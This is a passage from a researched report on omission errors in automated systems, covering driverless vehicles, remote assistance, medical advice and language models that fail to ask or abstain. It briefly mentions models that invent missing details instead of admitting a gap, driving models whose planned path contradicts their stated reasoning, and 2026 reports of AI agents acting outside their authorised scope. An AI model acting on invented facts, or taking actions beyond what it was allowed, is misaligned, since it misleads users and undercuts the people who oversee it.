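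When the software also flagged notes that lacked a fact graded as less important, detection rose to 59.0%. But it then flagged 35.7% of the clean notes too, because good notes often leave out minor details.

There are several reasons for caution about the method:

- The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the test, which may have given it an advantage. A cruder recipe with different prompts also separated the notes well, scoring 0.817, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
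- A physician who didn't know which system had said what sided with the pipeline in all ten disagreements he examined. However, the physician was Fox.
- In 57 of the flawed notes, the missing fact was restated somewhere else, usually under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of these and the single-answer method flagged four.
- On notes from commercial products, the false alarm rates rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the other method. A user would have to set new thresholds on their own notes.

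The pipeline was also worse than ordinary judges at ranking notes with added or altered facts (its discrimination was 0.661), probably because an invented symptom doesn't remove anything from the list. A hospital that adopted the pipeline would still need a separate check for wrong statements.

### Physicians and planted errors

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

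The physicians missed most of the errors, but they missed both kinds about equally, which counts against the idea that people are generally blind to omissions. This is only one study, and its task differed from checking notes, so it can't show exactly how people and language models compare.

The physicians' training may have helped them, because a doctor reading a message about a new medicine already knows roughly what it should mention. Engineers reviewing one of the first driverless shuttles would have had much less experience of what such a vehicle needs to do.

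### From a missing fact to a missing response

In the clinical and AbsenceBench experiments, a complete source existed, and the researchers knew what was missing from the text because they had removed it. Designers looking for responses missing from a system have no such source. For example, a shuttle's designers have no transcript of everything that will happen on its route. Clinical advice that leaves out an action the patient needs is closer to a design omission than a clinical note that leaves out something people said.

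The chance of finding an omission with a list depends on two things:

chance of finding it = chance that it is on the list × chance that the check then notices it is absent

In a test on clinical notes from invented consultations, the researchers' software recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human writers had recorded. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for a shuttle, because there is no full set of necessary responses to compare the list with. If a list contained only half of those responses, checking every item on it perfectly would still miss the other half.

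Design reviewers can still borrow the method. Someone who hasn't read the specification, and so can't copy its functions, would first write down what the shuttle should do, for example after asking bus and delivery drivers how they react when a truck backs towards them. They would grade each response by importance, so that trivial gaps don't obscure serious ones. A second person would then search the specification for each response. A reviewer can tell by looking whether the shuttle warns a vehicle that is backing towards it, but not whether the specification is complete.

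A fairly simple experiment could test whether engineers notice missing responses less often than wrong ones, and whether writing their own list of responses helps. Researchers could give engineers several versions of a vehicle specification, some with a response removed and others with a response made wrong, and ask half of the engineers to write the list before reading. The results would apply only to responses that the researchers had thought of.

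## Experiments on people and general-purpose models as the fallback

A design review can find only the missing responses that somebody thinks of. To handle the others, a system needs a fallback that can work out a response as it operates. Designers have mostly given this job to people, either in the vehicle or at a remote desk. Some developers now expect general-purpose AI models, which learn from a broad range of text and images, to do it instead.

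### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover time runs from an alert or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Average takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that they needed that long.

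Comparisons within the same study show what changes the time:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Only a visual alert, without sound or vibration* | 1.41 s longer |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s longer |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 s longer |
| No alert | 0.58 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s longer |
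| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 s shorter |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The gain from a second attempt suggests that practised participants may be faster than a driver whose car has never asked for help before.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a smaller review of 51 studies, reports that alerts shortened takeover times by 64.7%, a much larger effect than Zhang and colleagues found. It also reports shorter rather than longer times in heavier traffic. The effect of an alert matters most for omission errors, because a system that hasn't detected that it is unprepared won't issue an alert. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without an alert, so most of this evidence is about drivers who received a warning.

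*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) adds that individual drivers can take much longer than the average, and that collisions come from these slow cases. It also points out that the analysis measured how soon people acted, not how well. By that measure, a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds has a good takeover time even after swerving into the next lane.

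In Tempe, the car first detected the pedestrian from about 110 metres away. Stopping from 44 miles an hour takes about 28 metres at 7 metres per second squared, so an operator alerted at that moment would have had about 4.2 seconds to start braking. The average takeover time is 2.72 seconds. Using a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds, bringing the total to 4.05 seconds and leaving almost no margin. But the system was not due to alert the operator until about 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than the shortest average takeover time in any of the studies.

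The 11 seconds in Las Vegas would have been enough for most simulator drivers to intervene, but those drivers had a steering wheel and pedals in front of them, while the attendant's controller was in a storage compartment. In San Francisco, the car paused for about a twentieth of a second before it began to drag the pedestrian, so nobody could have intervened before it moved.

### Remote assistance

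In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested a seven-screen remote assistance desk with 34 people who had engineering qualifications. A simulated vehicle requested help when it couldn't determine whether a puddle was an obstacle, when a parked vehicle blocked its lane, and when a closed road forced it to change route. Participants took an average of 6 to 8 seconds to accept a request, then 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it, depending on the situation and their workload. They resolved the puddle request fastest because they only had to give permission to drive on.

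Some trials added a memory task to imitate a busy shift. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the one heard one place earlier or, in a harder version, two places earlier. They took 6.8 seconds longer to resolve a request with the harder version than with the easier one, but neither version's times differed clearly from those without a memory task. Participants always did the trials without the memory task before those with it, so practice may have hidden part of the effect of workload.

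A delay of up to a minute is acceptable under German law, which doesn't allow remote assistance to be time-critical. The vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself and then wait. Just accepting a request would have used more than half of the 11 seconds in Las Vegas. The desk also suggested a type of action for each request, such as giving clearance or setting a new path. It might have no suitable suggestion for a situation that nobody had prepared for.

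Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied what happens when several vehicles need help at once. Their 23 participants guided simulated cars through roadworks, with one to four requests arriving together and 120 seconds to resolve them all. Participants could draw a path with the mouse, place points for the car to follow, or choose from paths the system offered. They preferred choosing an offered path and resolved the fewest requests when drawing. They could handle several requests at once, but their performance worsened, and four at once was already very demanding in pilot tests. The simulation left out network delay, so the same work would probably be harder on a real road.

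Choosing among the paths the software offers puts the least burden on the person, but it works only if one of them is suitable. When the system has no prepared response to the situation, the assistant may need one of the slower methods.

Companies assign far more than four vehicles to each person, assuming that few will need help at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, 70 people could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. Waymo's agents may answer yes-or-no questions much faster. None of the seven companies that replied to the senator's inquiry disclosed how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how close a fleet normally comes to a backlog like the one that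 stalled Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which ran the inquiry, found that network delay varied between companies and that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was safe. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant. The office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car, probably the one that passed the school bus in Austin on an assistant's advice.

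### When asking is worth the interruption

Suppose that interrupting a person costs 1 unit and a wrong unaided action costs 500. If the system's chance of being wrong is p, acting alone has an expected cost of 500p. Asking is cheaper when

500p > 1, or p > 0.2%

By this rule, a system that is 99% likely to be right should still ask. But the rule assumes that the person always answers correctly and in time.

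Suppose instead that a correct answer arrives in time with probability r, and that otherwise the system does what it would have done alone. Asking then prevents only a share r of the errors, and it pays when

p > 1 ÷ (500 × r)

The threshold rises to 0.4% if half of the answers arrive in time, and to 2% if one in ten does. If none do, asking is never worthwhile, however likely the system is to be wrong.

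A wrong answer can do more damage than a late one, because the system may abandon a correct action to follow it. If the person always answers in time but is wrong with probability w, and the system always obeys, asking costs 1 + 500w. It pays when

p > 0.2% + w

If the person is wrong 3% of the time, the threshold rises to 3.2%, 16 times the original figure, so a system with a 1% chance of error would do better not to ask. The Waymo car in Austin had already stopped correctly for the bus when it asked, and the wrong answer made matters worse.

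The cost of 1 also applies only if the system can wait safely for a reply. If waiting means stopping in a fast lane, at a cost of 50, the threshold is 10% even with a perfect assistant.

At the original threshold, only one question in 500 would prevent an error. A person who answers hundreds of unnecessary questions may become careless, which raises w. A designer therefore needs to consider how many questions a threshold will produce before setting it.

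Answers also lose value as work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for office, programming and other software tasks, then gave it to AI agents at fixed points during the work. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed. The results from one set of tasks were:

| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
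|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. An agent that has spent half its time writing the wrong report can't get that time back. A very late answer may even disrupt work that would otherwise have succeeded, as seems to have happened with data sources at 90%. Some of the groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

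In 300 further sessions, the agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, which was too late to help much if the missing information was the goal.

### Whether language models ask or abstain

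To apply a threshold, a system needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being wrong. Researchers have indirectly tested whether language models can make this estimate by giving them questions that have no definite answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, says it doesn't know, or otherwise avoids a definite answer. Other questions rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting the information before the final question.

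The 20 models did well on some datasets and almost never abstained on others. Among the Llama models, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were based on. They often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

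AbstentionBench tested models including GPT-4o and o1, which are now several generations old, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. These results are good evidence that better problem solving doesn't automatically bring better abstention, but weak evidence about the latest systems.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models recognise a gap and whether they act on it. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the question itself, they nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant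 Wikipedia passages.

The title of the study probably overstates how well the models identify ambiguous questions. Most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would identify 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models are also old, and the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4.1. But a designer could still use the result by having the software check separately for missing information before the model answers.

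Training can make AI agents better at choosing when to ask a question and what to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, hides obstacles in tasks so that an agent discovers them only while working. An agent's F1 score falls if it asks needless questions or fails to ask about an obstacle. After training on this score, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in subject areas it had not been trained on.

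Better detection may not be enough, though. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built 423 conversations in which the user leaves out something important and a simulated user answers any clarifying question. They added software that read a model's internal signals and prompted it to ask when information seemed to be missing. Task success came within 0.08 of what perfect detection would achieve, but it wasn't reliably better than letting the model answer as usual. Most of the remaining shortfall came from how the models used the clarification.

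### Omitted actions in medical advice

A general-purpose model can also give a correct answer that leaves out something the person needs. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured this with 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as a commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

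The main comparison covers 20 language models and four commercial tools that search medical sources before answering, and it includes tests run in May and June 2026. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that always recommended doing nothing. Its omissions could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. Doing nothing is therefore not a neutral default in medicine, just as stopping is not always safe for a vehicle.

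The 80% figure needs some care because the grading software often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. Prompts that encouraged complete answers helped the general-purpose models, so some could supply more of the right actions than they normally did. But the specialists knew what those actions were, so the study doesn't show how models perform where nobody has worked out the right response.

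*IatroBench* (2026) reports similar results from a preregistered analysis of six models. Average scores for harm from omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged above 0.61 for harm from commission. On the preregistered test, the difference was statistically significant for five of the six models. A version of Anthropic's Opus did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall pattern.

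Wu and colleagues then tested whether doctors and models could fill in each other's omissions. They asked 101 physicians to write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. Many left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested to them. Plans that added every suggestion to what the doctors wrote would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and the model's, so each had thought of actions the other had missed.

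### Driving models that reason in language

Some developers are building driving systems on models that process images and language together and produce a path for the vehicle. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these models particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations because they have broad knowledge of the world. A model that has learned from millions of descriptions of deliveries may predict what a reversing truck will do, even if its driving data contains none.

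*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system that writes out the causes behind a decision before planning a path. Its developers report that further training improved the quality of the reasoning by 45% and its consistency with the planned actions by 37%. Another AI model judged the reasoning, so the 45% figure doesn't directly measure better driving.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, provide a more independent test. They recorded 1,000 unusual scenarios over two years, including accidents, road closures and construction zones. Each model planned a path from the camera images. The researchers scored the path against several acceptable and unacceptable manoeuvres, and compared it with the actions the model had described in its reasoning.

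| Type of model | Models | Average planning score | Scenarios in which the path matched all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving models without language reasoning | 3 | 2.74 to 3.52 | Not applicable |
| Driving models with language reasoning | 4 | 3.13 to 5.06 | 14% to 39% |
| General-purpose models | 3 | 3.57 to 4.18 | 30% to 39% |

All three general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, had no special training in driving but outscored the driving models that don't reason in language. This is the best evidence here that general competence carries over to rare situations. But the models also differ in size and training data, so reasoning may not be the whole cause. The scores were still low, mostly between 3 and 5, which is the range the researchers give to paths that ignore an instruction or have the wrong speed.

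Across all the reasoning models, including three designed for robots, the path contradicted at least part of the reasoning in 50% to 97% of scenarios. In one example, a model described slowing down and steering left because the right side of its lane was closed, then planned to continue straight ahead at the same speed. The reasoning was usually better than the path, and planning typically improved when the researchers used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn the described actions into a path. A system can therefore describe a suitable response that the vehicle doesn't carry out.

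*CausalDriveBench* (2026) asked 13 models about causes and effects in real driving scenes, including what would happen if something in the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% of questions correctly, and four scored below random guessing. When the premise changed, most models either overreacted, which is roughly a commission error, or kept to their original path, which is roughly an omission.

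These tests also depend on somebody's list of rare situations. *SteerVLA* (2026) uses a general model to direct a separate driving model, and tests the pair on 11 scenarios from an existing collection. Good results would show that the system can handle those 11, and perhaps similar ones, but someone already knew these scenarios well enough to build them in a simulator.

### General competence and improvised responses

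People who favour general models argue that nobody needs to list every situation if the system can reason about a new one, as a human driver does when meeting a rolling roadblock for the first time. Results from Wagner and colleagues give this view some support, as does NOHARM, in which every model did better than a fixed policy of doing nothing.

The opposing view is that a general model fills the gap with an improvised response, which may itself be a commission error. If the model invents a weight for the dog, it may give a dangerous dose where it would otherwise have given no answer. In 2026, AI developers reported cases of their agents acting outside their authorised scope. An agent that can find its own way around an obstacle may choose one that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

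Both views can be right, because an improvised response can succeed more often than a default and still do more harm. In an invented example, a fleet of cars meets 1,000 situations it has no specific response for. Cars that always stop handle 800 of them acceptably, and each of the other 200 causes 10 units of harm, mostly by blocking traffic, for a total of 2,000. Cars that improvise handle 950 acceptably, but each of their 50 failures causes 100 units of harm because the car was moving, for a total of 5,000. Improvising would do no more harm than stopping only if it failed 20 times or fewer.

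Improvised responses are also harder to test than written rules. In NOHARM, every model performed worse when details of a case changed in ways that specialists had agreed should not affect the advice. A driving model might similarly respond well to a reversing truck in a test but badly to a truck of another colour, so one successful test is weaker evidence for the model than for a rule that depends only on distance.

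Designers can limit the damage by letting the model choose freely only among actions that are easy to reverse, such as slowing down, sounding the horn or asking for help. They still have to connect the model to the equipment those actions require, such as the horn.
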